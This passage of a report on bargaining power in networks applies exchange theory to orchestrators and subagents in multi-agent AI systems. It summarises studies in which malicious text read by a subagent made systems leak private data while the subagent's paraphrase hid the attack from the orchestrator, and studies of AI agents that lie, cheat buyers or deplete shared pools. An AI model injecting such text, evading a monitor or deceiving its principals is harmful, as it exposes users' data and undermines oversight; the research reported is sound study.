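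Half deals help only if the network contains a loop with an odd number of agents, such as a triangle. A star has no loops. A market where orchestrators deal only with subagents has no odd loops, however many orchestrators there are, so it always has a stable outcome. Links between agents on the same side, such as lateral links, can create odd loops and leave the market without a stable outcome.

Kleinberg and Tardos also showed how to compute a balanced outcome. Draief and Vojnović (2012), in *Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks*, describe the procedure:

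1. Find a set of deals with the largest total gain. Every stable outcome uses such a set. Agents without a deal get 0.
2. For everyone else, choose payoffs that make the smallest margin as large as possible. An agent's margin is how far its payoff is above 0. An unused link's margin is how far the joint payoff of its two agents is above the value of the deal they are passing up.
3. Fix the payoffs of the agents whose margins can't rise any further, and repeat step 2 for the others.

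In the line of four, an outer agent's margin is 1 − x and the margin of the unused middle link is 2x − 1. Raising x lowers the first and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at x = 2/3. In general, the procedure needs at most as many rounds as there are agents, and a computer can do each round quickly. If the agents it reaches form a loop with an even number of members, the procedure can leave one payoff undetermined. This happens with two orchestrators and two subagents when each has one slot and every orchestrator is linked to every subagent. Any split is then balanced as long as both pairs use the same one.

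For agents with several slots, Farczadi and colleagues proved that stable and balanced outcomes still exist together. Their method converts the network into a larger one where every agent has one slot. It also runs in polynomial time, so the amount of computation doesn't grow exponentially with the network. When each agent has only one slot, a standard test from cooperative game theory can be used to check whether an outcome is balanced from total earnings alone. This test can fail when agents have more slots. Farczadi and colleagues give a network of six agents with two slots each in which a set of totals passes the test, although no balanced set of deals produces those totals. Checking a market of agents for balance would therefore require the terms of each deal as well as each agent's earnings.

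### Getting there by bargaining

Real parties bargain without a central algorithm, and they know only their own neighbours and perhaps the offers those neighbours have. Kleinberg and Tardos left open whether such bargaining would reach a balanced outcome.

Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, gave a partial answer that assumes everyone already has a partner. Their process repeatedly takes any pair whose split is out of balance and resets it by Nash's rule, using the current outside options. In the line of four, starting from even splits, the left inner agent's share moves to 3/4. The right one's then moves to 5/8, the left one's to 11/16 and the right one's to 21/32. The shares approach 2/3 but never reach it. They proved that the process always converges to a balanced outcome if one exists for the given pairing,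 but their upper bound on the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

That limit allows far more time than simple networks need. Draief and Vojnović studied a version in which all pairs adjust at once and every deal is worth the same. On a line or a loop, the time needed grows with the square of the number of deals. On a line with 10 deals, the distance from the final shares drops by almost two thirds about every 20 rounds. With 100 deals, the same drop takes about 2,000 rounds.

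Fixing the partners in advance is unrealistic, since a party that can't leave can't bargain by threatening to. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2015) removes this assumption. In each round, every agent tells each neighbour what it currently expects to get elsewhere, offers that neighbour a share under Nash's rule, and updates its expectations from the offers it receives. The best offers determine who partners with whom.

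One example is a line of four agents in which the deals between neighbors are worth 8, 6 and 2. Each agent starts by expecting nothing elsewhere, and after six rounds the offers stop changing, at 1.5, 6.5, 1 and 1. The second agent does well because it could give the third agent 1 and keep 5 from the deal worth 6. Nash's rule therefore gives it 5 plus half of the remaining 3 from the deal worth 8.

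Bayati and colleagues proved that this process nearly settles in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how many agents there are. If no deal is worth more than 1 and agents move their expectations halfway towards the latest offers, every expectation is within ε of the offers it should match after at most 4/(πε²) rounds. That is about 130 rounds for an error of 0.1 and 12,700 for 0.01. The result also holds for agents with several slots. Finding out who deals with whom can take longer, especially if two sets of deals are almost equally good.

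The speed depends on agents splitting the surplus equally. If one side of a market has slightly more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient, the time needed to settle on partners can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Two other assumptions matter for software. The first is that agents aren't strategic and so report their outside options truthfully, even though under Nash's rule a party that exaggerates its outside option by a dollar, and is believed, gains 50 cents. The second is that agents keep adjusting until the process settles. Bayati and colleagues acknowledge that a pair might prefer to close a deal early, which would change the options of everyone still bargaining.

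### The credibility objection

Each inner agent's 2/3 depends on a threat to leave its partner for the other inner agent. Rong and Tang argue that the outer agents shouldn't believe this threat. If the left inner agent breaks with its partner, it becomes the end of a line of three, and the other inner agent is in the middle with two partners competing for it. The middle agent then takes everything, so the agent that carried out the threat gets 0. Its credible outside option is therefore 0, whereas the balanced outcome assumes it is 1/3.

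An alternative is the credible bargaining solution. Each party's outside option in a deal is what it would get in a stable outcome of the network without the link between the two parties. Both must have the same stable outcome in mind, and the solution as a whole must also be stable. When all deals are worth the same, a deal must be split evenly if the largest total gain is impossible without it, while any stable division is acceptable for the other deals.

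Both deals in the line of four are indispensable in this sense, so all four agents get 1/2. In a line of three, neither deal is indispensable, and the middle agent still gets 1. Rong and Tang's theorems cover only two-sided markets with one slot each, but the same reasoning suggests that the results about spare subagents still hold, because an idle subagent is available as soon as talks fail. The objection applies when the alternative partner is already busy with someone else.

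The orchestrator's 3/4 share in the network with one lateral link is of this more doubtful kind, because it depends on luring S2 or S3 away. Rong and Tang's rule gives no alternative figure, because after a break with S1, the orchestrator, S2 and S3 form a triangle, which has no stable outcome.

Credibility in the credible bargaining solution is defined only one step ahead. The parties expect some stable outcome after a breakdown, but not necessarily one that the solution would itself select. Requiring full foresight, so that the expected outcome must also be one the solution would select, would leave even a line of three agents without a stable solution. If the middle agent broke with one partner, it would split the gain evenly with the other. Its outside option would then be 1/2 and its share 3/4. But the partner left out gets nothing and would offer the middle agent more, so that division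 isn't stable.

### How well the predictions fit people

*Commitment and (in) Efficiency* (Agranov and Elliott, 2020) reports an experiment that separates the two theories. People bargained in a line of four where the two outer deals were worth 20 each and the middle one was worth 15, 25 or 30. The paper's supplementary appendix derives the balanced prediction and reports average payoffs for experienced players in groups that made both outer deals. The table compares these figures with those from the previous section's experiments, in which every deal was worth 24 points, and shows the favoured position's share of a deal in percent.

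| Network and position | Balanced | Credible | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three, middle | 100 | 100 | about 96 |
| Line of five, next to the ends (first deals) | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Line of four, inner (first deals) | 67 | 50 | 59 |
| Hub with three partners, two of them linked | 75 | none | 58–63 |
| Line of four, middle deal worth 15 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Line of four, middle deal worth 25 | 75 | 63 | 56 |
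| Line of four, middle deal worth 30 | 83 | 75 | 61 |

The balanced outcome correctly identifies the favoured position in every row except the one where nobody had an advantage, but it always overstates the advantage, often by a lot. The credible solution is closer to the results in all three of Agranov and Elliott's networks. In the ordinary line of four, the two theories miss by about the same amount in opposite directions. Neither explains the line of five, where both predict that the favoured agents take everything. Both theories do better when nobody faces exclusion. When people could deal with all their partners, most deals were even, as the calculation for three slots and three subagents would suggest.

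Other evidence is also mixed. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that in markets with equal numbers on both sides, no existing rule for choosing among stable outcomes explained individual payoffs, either in its own experiment or in others. Results also depended on whether an even split was stable, which fits Agranov and Elliott's data. People split evenly in the network where the middle deal is worth 15, and an even split is stable there because the two inner players already get 10 each and cannot both do better by sharing 15.

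Part of the gap comes from the order in which deals close, which also mattered in the line of five. When the middle deal was worth 25, the inner player who closed first averaged 12.0 out of 20, close to the credible prediction of 12.5, while the one who closed second averaged only 10.1. The theories treat all deals as simultaneous, so they can't predict this difference.

People also fail to produce the largest total gain, which every stable outcome requires. In the main session of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments with 36 people, participants closed 92 percent of the possible deals. More than half of the lost money came from linked pairs who could still have closed a deal but hadn't agreed on a split.

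In Agranov and Elliott's networks, the loss instead came from the two inner players dealing with each other, which left the outer players with nothing. When their deal was worth 30, this cut the total gain from 40 to 30. The outcome depended heavily on who made the first accepted offer. When an outer player made it, 95 percent of groups went on to make both outer deals, compared with only 2 percent when an inner player did.

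## Standing on the only route between others

In the bargaining networks discussed so far, a party could deal only with its direct neighbours. In many networks, parties can also deal with others further away, as long as someone in between passes things along. A coffee farmer reaches supermarkets through processors, exporters and roasters, and in the financial analysis the client gets agent C's figures only through agent A. The party in between can block or change what passes through it, or charge for passing it along, so it doesn't need to threaten to deal with someone else.

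### Betweenness, structural holes and critical intermediaries

The sociologist Linton Freeman introduced the usual measure of this position, betweenness, in 1977. It is based on the share of the shortest routes between each pair of other nodes that pass through a given node. In a star, the hub lies on the only route between any two outer nodes, so its share is 1 for every pair.

The sociologist Ronald Burt looked instead at the gap that the middle party fills. A structural hole is a missing link between two people or groups whom a third party can connect. Burt also devised a score, constraint, that is low for someone with many such gaps around them. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, apply it to networks of learning agents and give the formula:

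constraint of i = sum over i's contacts j of (p_ij + sum over q of p_iq × p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's links that go to j, and q runs over the contacts i and j have in common. A hub with ten contacts that aren't linked to each other scores 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1. Each of the ten is linked only to the hub and scores 1.

Economists often use a stricter idea, the critical intermediary, which lies on every route between two others. If there is any way around it, however long, it isn't critical. A tourist going by train from London to the Louvre can choose among taxis, buses and underground lines at both ends, but only Eurostar runs trains between the two cities.

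*Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020), a review of research on go-betweens, traces the subject partly to Freeman and Burt and partly to Cook and Emerson's work on exclusive exchange partners. Power from controlling a route and power from excluding others therefore share a history, although they can favour opposite positions in the same network.

### What the only route is worth

*Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2007) proposes a rule for dividing gains. Each pair of nodes that can reach each other, directly or through others, produces a gain of 1, which the pair splits equally with every critical intermediary, meaning a node that lies on every path between them. Two nodes with no critical intermediary get 1/2 each, and if there is one, all three get 1/3. Other intermediaries get nothing, because competition between routes would drive their fees to zero.

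A hub linked to ten outer nodes gets 1/2 from each of the ten pairs it belongs to and 1/3 from each of the 45 pairs it connects, for a total of 5 + 15 = 20. Each outer node gets 1/2 from its pair with the hub and 1/3 from each of its nine pairs with other outer nodes, for a total of 3.5.

Now add a second hub with links to the same ten nodes. Any two outer nodes can connect through either hub, and the hubs can reach each other through any of the ten. Nobody is critical any more, so all 66 pairs split their gain evenly and each of the 12 nodes gets 11 × 1/2 = 5.5. The first hub has lost almost three quarters of its earnings without losing a single link. (A lateral link between two outer nodes would have cost it only 1/3.)

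The undercutting argument assumes that the two ends can pick a route after they see the fees. In an earlier version of the paper, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) also consider parties who must commit to a shortest route beforehand. Everyone on that route then gets an equal share, regardless of what other routes exist. If the outer nodes divide their business evenly between the two hubs, each hub earns about 12.8 and each outer node about 4.0.

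| | One hub | Two hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's betweenness for any two outer nodes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hub's constraint | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairs for which the hub is critical | 45 | 0 |
| Hub's earnings if routes compete | 20 | 5.5 |
| Outer node's earnings if routes compete | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Hub's earnings if parties commit to a route first | 20 | 12.8 |
| Outer node's earnings if parties commit to a route first | 3.5 | 4.0 |

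So a rival orchestrator may do much less to weaken the first one if clients have to build their software around one of the two before they learn its terms. The table is also relevant to the proposal to monitor networks of agents for concentrations of power. Adding a second hub doesn't change the first hub's constraint, which depends only on whether a node's contacts are linked to each other. The first hub's betweenness falls by half, while its income from connecting others falls to zero if routes compete. A monitor would also have to check whether other agents could bypass a node, and how easily.

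The same rule reverses the ranking in the five-person line from the exclusion experiments:

F – E – D – E – F

The E's did best when each person could make only one deal. If instead all ten pairs can deal through the people between them, D gets 2.70, each E gets 2.37 and each F gets 1.28. D gets the most because it is the only connection between the two halves. Bonacich's measure with a positive β gave the same order.

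### Experiments with intermediaries who set prices

An equal split is only one way intermediaries might share a gain. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2017) studies intermediaries who set their own prices. In its model, a good has to travel from a source to a destination. All the intermediaries post their prices at the same time, and the good takes the cheapest route if the total price doesn't exceed what the trade is worth.

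Their theory predicts that, if trade takes place, the intermediaries together get either the whole gain or none of it. They get all of it if at least one of them is critical, but the theory doesn't determine which of them receive it. They can also get all of it when none of them is critical, if the intermediaries on one route happen to charge too much for anyone to trade through it.

Choi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, detailed in their 2014 working version, with 156 students at University College London. Each student played 60 rounds, with 100 tokens at stake per trade. Some played in rings of 4, 6 or 10 intermediaries, where two routes connect any two points. Others played in a ring of six hubs, each with two outer nodes attached. An outer node could reach the rest of the network only through its hub, which made the hub critical. The figures below are averages for trades in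 the last 20 rounds.

| Situation | Intermediaries' share of the gain |
|---|---|
| One route with one critical intermediary | 99% |
| One route with two critical intermediaries | about 96%, split roughly equally |
| Two routes with at least one critical intermediary | 62–83% |
| Two routes with none critical, in the network with hubs | about 28% |
| Rings of 6 and 10 | 10–20% |
| Ring of 4 | about 5% |

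In one situation, two routes, one with three links and the other with five, shared a single critical intermediary, which charged close to 50 tokens. The one other intermediary on the short route charged about 24, and the three others on the long route charged about 8 each. Competition had made the two routes equally expensive, but the critical intermediary collected its fee whichever route was used. In situations like this, critical intermediaries took between 67 and 80 percent of all fees.

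The high fees rarely stopped trade, which went through in 95 percent of rounds in the network with hubs and in every round in the rings. In this experiment, being critical changed who got the money but had little effect on the total amount.

The 99 percent share is probably near the upper limit of what an intermediary can take. Under Goyal and Vega-Redondo's rule, a single critical intermediary would get a third. People usually take much less when they are free to divide money with a passive partner, and Choi and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken more here because they felt they had earned their position. The design also gave the source and the destination no say over the price, so neither could hold out for better terms.

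A follow-up, *Trading in Complex Networks*, placed 26 people in each of two larger networks that had no critical intermediaries. Location had little effect on prices in these networks. This fits the idea that being on many routes is worth little if others can go around you, but the experiment didn't test how a critical intermediary would behave in a large network.

### Gatekeepers

The party in the middle gets less if the other side can bargain. *The Impact of Status Differences on Gatekeeping* (Corra, 2014) defines a gatekeeper as someone who controls access to benefits that they don't own. One example is from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in a factory where the tool-cage attendant always served long-term workers first. He gave the attendant a ham won in the Christmas lottery, and from then on got tools in turn with the long-term workers.

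The theory uses the resistance formula from network exchange theory. Suppose that a gatekeeper and a client have 29 points to divide, and that the client can go on to a second deal only if they agree. Without the second deal, each would get 14.5. If the client expects to earn 14.5 from the second deal, it also loses that amount if they fail to agree. Their resistances are equal when the gatekeeper gets 17.28 and the client 11.72. The gatekeeper's fee is the 2.78 it gets above an equal split. If the second deal were worth 100 to the client, the fee would be 8.65. The fee therefore rises with the value of access, but much more slowly.

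Corra reports that the theory correctly predicted the fees in a 2002 study by Corra and Willer, *The Gatekeeper*. Fees depended on the value of the access, and a gatekeeper could charge one only if it had a monopoly. Several gatekeepers could charge fees only by organizing a shared monopoly, for example through licensing. This agrees with the case of two hubs, and it suggests that two competing orchestrators might try to form a shared monopoly too.

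An agent marketplace would be a gatekeeper in this sense if it were the only way to reach paying clients. Inside a coding tool, where no agent pays another, the orchestrator instead controls the flow of information.

### What gets lost on the way to the orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common industry design, in which only the orchestrator knows about all the agents and each subagent works without knowing that the others exist. With 20 subagents and one user, the orchestrator is critical for 210 pairs, of which 190 are pairs of subagents and 20 pair a subagent with the user. The isolation has a safety benefit because a compromised subagent knows too little about the system to do much harm.

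An orchestrator can inspect everything that passes through it and still miss a problem that a subagent has reworded, because it usually sees its subagents' reports and not the material behind them. Naik and colleagues tested whether malicious text in the data that one subagent reads could make a whole system leak private information, despite access controls. In their main tests, the attack sometimes worked with four of the five models, all from 2025. When they paired a robust orchestrator with a vulnerable subagent, the subagent's paraphrase hid the purpose of the malicious text, so the orchestrator detected nothing suspicious. The robust model gave more protection as the subagent than as the orchestrator.

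Facts also disappear when nobody is attacking the system. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 232 tasks across five topologies by planting a unique string, such as the identifier of a data source, in one agent's context and checking how far it travelled through a team. With GPT-4.1 mini, the string's survival rate was 96 to 100 percent in the topologies where agents could send it directly, 78 percent in trees, and 50 percent in graphs where several branches merge into one agent.

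Merging seems to cause the losses. At each handover, agents in the merging graphs dropped the string 1.6 to 5 times as often as agents in a chain. Neither the length of the route nor the average number of inputs explained the difference. In many of the failures, an agent received the string from one branch but left it out of the merged answer.

Mazumder and colleagues give an example from software operations. One agent specifies a verified software package to install. A second agent, with different information, names another package. A third combines their reports into a valid configuration file that passes every check on the final result but omits the verified package. A user who sees only the finished file can't tell that one of the agents specified the right package.

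The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the string had to survive word for word, so a correct paraphrase counted as a loss, and all four models in the study were small. The best of them, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, scored 94 percent overall but also had the largest gap between merging graphs and chains, a factor of 5. Better models may lose fewer facts overall and still lose them mainly where reports are merged.

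The five topologies didn't include a plain star with an orchestrator, but an orchestrator's job is to combine reports, so it probably has the same problem. Adding layers of managers would create more places where the problem can occur. People have trouble in this position too. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports experiments in which groups of 18 with a single person at the centre often pooled their knowledge badly, even when most members had correct information.

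### How a subagent can have power over the orchestrator

Add the source of the information to the drawing, and the financial analysis contains this line:

filings – agent B – agent A – client

If B has the only login to the database, A and B are both critical intermediaries between the filings and the client. A gives B its instructions, but neither is easier to bypass on this route. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, two critical intermediaries on a single route took roughly equal shares. A is critical for many more pairs than B is, which gives it more power in the system as a whole. But A depends on B for any fact that only B has seen and A can't check.

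A login that both A and B can use wouldn't necessarily end this dependence. A delegated the search to avoid reading the filings itself, and it can fully check B's summary only by reading them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests how well models cope with sources they can't check directly. In one experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information about the world comes from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The listener isn't told that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts an honest scout.

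As the lies became more frequent, Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62 percent accuracy, while its stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible result, which a listener gets by ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts contradict it.

That method needs overlapping reports. In the scout experiment a false report conflicts with another report, but an orchestrator usually divides a task so that no two subagents do the same work. If B alone searches the filings and misses one, no other report contradicts it, so even a model that is very good at spotting contradictions would not catch the mistake. Dividing the work this way makes the system efficient, but it also removes the orchestrator's easiest way of catching errors.

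A second experiment posed the opposite problem. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each of the decisive facts for the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

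Guessing between two options would be right 50 percent of the time, and most of these groups did worse. Anthropic describes two failures that are also familiar from research on people. An agent may never mention its private fact, or it may mention the fact and then give up once the others seem to agree.

These groups had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator that collects reports faces both difficulties. Its subagents must recognize which of their findings matter, although they may know little about the overall task, and it must give one dissenting report enough weight. Making it more trusting would help with the hidden facts but leave it more exposed to the lying scout, while making it more suspicious would do the opposite. Anthropic argues that people avoid this dilemma by making trust conditional, through means such as reputation, courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

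### When the subagent has something to gain

In the cases so far, subagents have misled the orchestrator by mistake, under an attacker's influence, or because the experimenters scripted them to lie. An agent from a separate firm may also have a financial reason to mislead it. Economists study this problem in markets for expert services, such as car repair or medicine, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Even afterwards, the buyer may not be able to tell whether the service was the right one.

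*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. Four experts compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer.

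An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment for a small one, or giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. A firm that rents out agent B could cheat in much the same ways with quick and thorough searches.

In theory, letting buyers see which treatment they got should help a great deal. If they can't see it, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment, competition pushes its price down to 3, and the market as a whole earns 12. If they can, an expert has to charge the price of the treatment it actually gave, and buyers can protect themselves by comparing markups. An expert that charges 5 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes 3 on the first and 1 on the second, so it has a reason to give everyone the cheap one. An expert that charges 3 and 7 makes 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. Sensible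 buyers should choose the second expert, and the market then earns 24.

The GPT-5.1 buyers instead looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the markups implied, so being able to see the treatment brought no clear improvement. When the market ran for only one round, many buyers stayed out. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most of them in, but the experts kept cheating. Letting buyers recognize experts from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

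Cheating almost disappeared when experts were instructed to care about fairness or the total gain. A liability rule, which forces experts to solve the buyer's problem, brought every buyer into the market but still let experts overcharge.

A subagent's private knowledge therefore gives it more power in some kinds of work than in others. An orchestrator can run a subagent's code and refuse to pay if the tests fail, which comes close to holding the subagent liable. The orchestrator has no similar test for whether a search missed something important.

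The experts also didn't profit much from their advantage. Prices were lower than in comparable experiments with people, and more of the gain went to the buyers. The experts could decide what work they did and misreport it, but they still competed with each other on price. An orchestrator that depends on subagents hired in such a market is likely to get cheap work that is worse than it looks.

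## Whether AI agents bargain at all

The results about dividing gains assume that the parties have separate interests and that each can turn down a deal. Firms that trade with each other meet both conditions. Whether AI agents also meet them depends mostly on who owns the agents and what their developers train or instruct them to maximize.

| Case | Example | Can an agent hold out for better terms? | Do the results on dividing gains apply? |
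|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's tools | An orchestrator in a coding tool and the subagents it creates | No | Hardly |
| One operator, separate scores | Two teams of agents that share a computing budget | Yes, until the operator overrules it | Partly |
| Different owners | A retailer's buying agent and a supplier's sales agent | Yes | Fully |

Control of routes and permissions matters in all three cases because its effects don't depend on the agents' interests. An agent that merges reports can lose a fact, and an agent without a login can't open a database.

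### Subagents as tools

In a coding tool, the orchestrator creates the subagents it deals with. In *SwarmBench*, a 2026 test of how well models orchestrate, the orchestrator defines a new subagent by choosing its role, model, tools and starting context. The subagent has no outside option, whereas the orchestrator never lacks partners because it can create another subagent if one does badly.

Bargaining theory does not fit an orchestrator and its subagent, because the subagent has no payoff of its own and so there is nothing to divide. Taken literally, the theory would give the orchestrator the whole gain. The subagent may fail, or decline a task that its model was trained to refuse, but neither is an attempt to get better terms.

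Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 shows how training can build in this one-sidedness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies it as the only industrial system in its survey whose developers publicly disclose training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The system can use up to 100 subagents. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updates only the orchestrator, while the subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their outputs as observations about the environment, much like web search results.

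The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward is for creating subagents, since the orchestrator might otherwise settle into doing everything itself. The second is for subtasks that subagents complete, which discourages creating useless subagents to collect the first reward. The third is for the quality of the final result. The developers reduce λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

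This formula doesn't reward subagents. A person who got nothing from every deal would eventually stop making deals, but a frozen subagent can't learn to hold out for better terms. The developers chose this design because training all the agents together tends to be unstable, and because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well.

They also measure time in a way that makes spare subagents cheap:

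critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Ten subagents that each take 20 steps in parallel count the same as one subagent that takes 20 steps. An extra subagent adds to the count only if it is the slowest, though it still uses computing power.

### Separate scores under one operator

A developer who also trains the subagents has to decide how much credit each one gets. If an orchestrator has one slot and two interchangeable subagents could fill it, the Shapley value gives the orchestrator 2/3 of the gain and each subagent 1/6, whereas the only stable division gives the orchestrator everything. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) favours the Shapley value for training, because the credit changes smoothly when the group's possible earnings change. It recommends using stability to analyse a federation of agents with independent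 owners. A developer who uses the Shapley value can therefore give credit to a subagent that would earn nothing in a market.

Suppose an operator runs a team of research agents and a team of coding agents on one computing budget and scores each team separately. Each team can raise its score by getting more of the budget, and either could withhold results that the other needs. Bargaining theory can describe trades between them. But the operator can change the scores, replace an agent or impose a split of the budget, so each team's outside option (what it gets without a deal) is whatever the operator allows.

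In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested a similar situation, in which four agents running on the same model draw on a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120, and each agent can normally take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. An agent earns 33 cents for each dollar it takes, while each dollar left in the pool earns each agent 25 cents, or a dollar for the group.

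Borah compared four equal agents with groups in which one agent had more power. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also moves last and can take everything left. In a fourth version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per model.

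| Rules | Average of six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Boss | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| King | 23 | 100 | 0 |
| King who can lie about the pool | 13 | 60 | 0 |

Models behaved very differently in the same position. In one run that Borah details, the GPT-4o king took little until the last round. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 percent of what was left, and the pool never survived beyond the first round. With GPT-5, the pool survived in every run with the $30 limit and in none without it.

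Taking so much usually didn't even benefit the king. Groups of four equal GPT-5 agents earned $925 on average, or $231 per agent. Groups with a king earned only $185 in total, so the king would have earned less than an average member of an equal group even if it had kept all of it. The same is true of three of the other five models.

Bargaining theory assumes that parties pursue their own gain competently, and most of these models did not. They date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The game also involved no bargaining, since the other agents couldn't make the king an offer or refuse one. Their shares depended on who moved last and who had a limit. When one operator runs all the agents, rules like these probably matter more than outside options.

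### Agents with different owners

Agents with different owners come closest to the parties in the theory, and companies already use them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers, and spent a week trading the personal belongings of employees in the company's San Francisco office. Liang and Xu note that the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

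Liang and Xu's own experiment is much larger, with 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that produces goods at $30 a unit negotiates the quantity and total payment with a retailer that sells them at $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

The models reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations. Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but the weakest model from each company accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of cases on average. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-level models and zero for the strongest ones, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Newer versions have replaced these models, so agents accepting losing deals is probably no longer a major obstacle to applying the theory.

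How the models divided the profit is harder to reconcile with bargaining theory, which does not account for which company made an agent. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models, although the rules and prompts were the same for all three.

The differences persisted when models from different companies met. Gemini 3 Pro got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27 percent as a seller. Capability helped within one company's range. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent from a GPT-5.2 seller, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent from the same seller. But Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, was the weakest seller in the cross-company matches, so the pattern in *Project Deal* doesn't extend across companies.

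The models did respond to patience, which is a source of bargaining power in the standard theory. Liang and Xu told both sides how much each would lose from a delay, and these figures accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. Unlike a person or a firm, an agent can have its losses from waiting set in its prompt, so an owner can tell it to act more patiently than the owner's real situation would justify.

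Small changes to the format also affected the outcome. When the agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini buyers' average share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

### Whether models use their alternatives

The theory of exchange networks depends on agents with better alternatives getting better deals. Liang and Xu did not test this, because they set every outside option to zero.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested this directly with four small OpenAI models. A buyer and a seller bargained over a house. The seller couldn't accept less than $225,000, and the buyer couldn't pay more than $235,000. Under these conditions, people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Shah and colleagues then made one side's position strong or weak by changing its outside option and its time pressure. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the agents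 also had details about the house and the area.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. This happened in only one of the eight comparisons, with GPT-4.1-mini as the buyer. In five there was no difference. In the other two, both with o4-mini, the stronger side got the worse price.

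This is the clearest evidence against applying the network results directly to AI agents, but it comes from old, small models. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company are too few to establish that. Liang and Xu's results on losing contracts suggest that at least some bargaining skills improve with capability.

An agent also gains nothing from having several possible partners if it doesn't compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents look for services for customers. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal they received. Second and third proposals often had a success rate between 0 and 7 percent. An orchestrator that behaved like this would get little benefit from a spare subagent, because the two subagents would compete to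 answer first and wouldn't need to undercut each other.

Language models may also ask for too little. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or reject. The study compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program that estimated how much the other players valued the chips and used those estimates to calculate which offers were worth making.

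In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain, and groups of language model agents achieved 62 percent. Across all versions, the program achieved 74 to 80 percent. People and language models got similar results but bargained differently. People made offers that looked fair, but others often rejected them. The language models made generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. The program asked for a lot, and its offers were often rejected.

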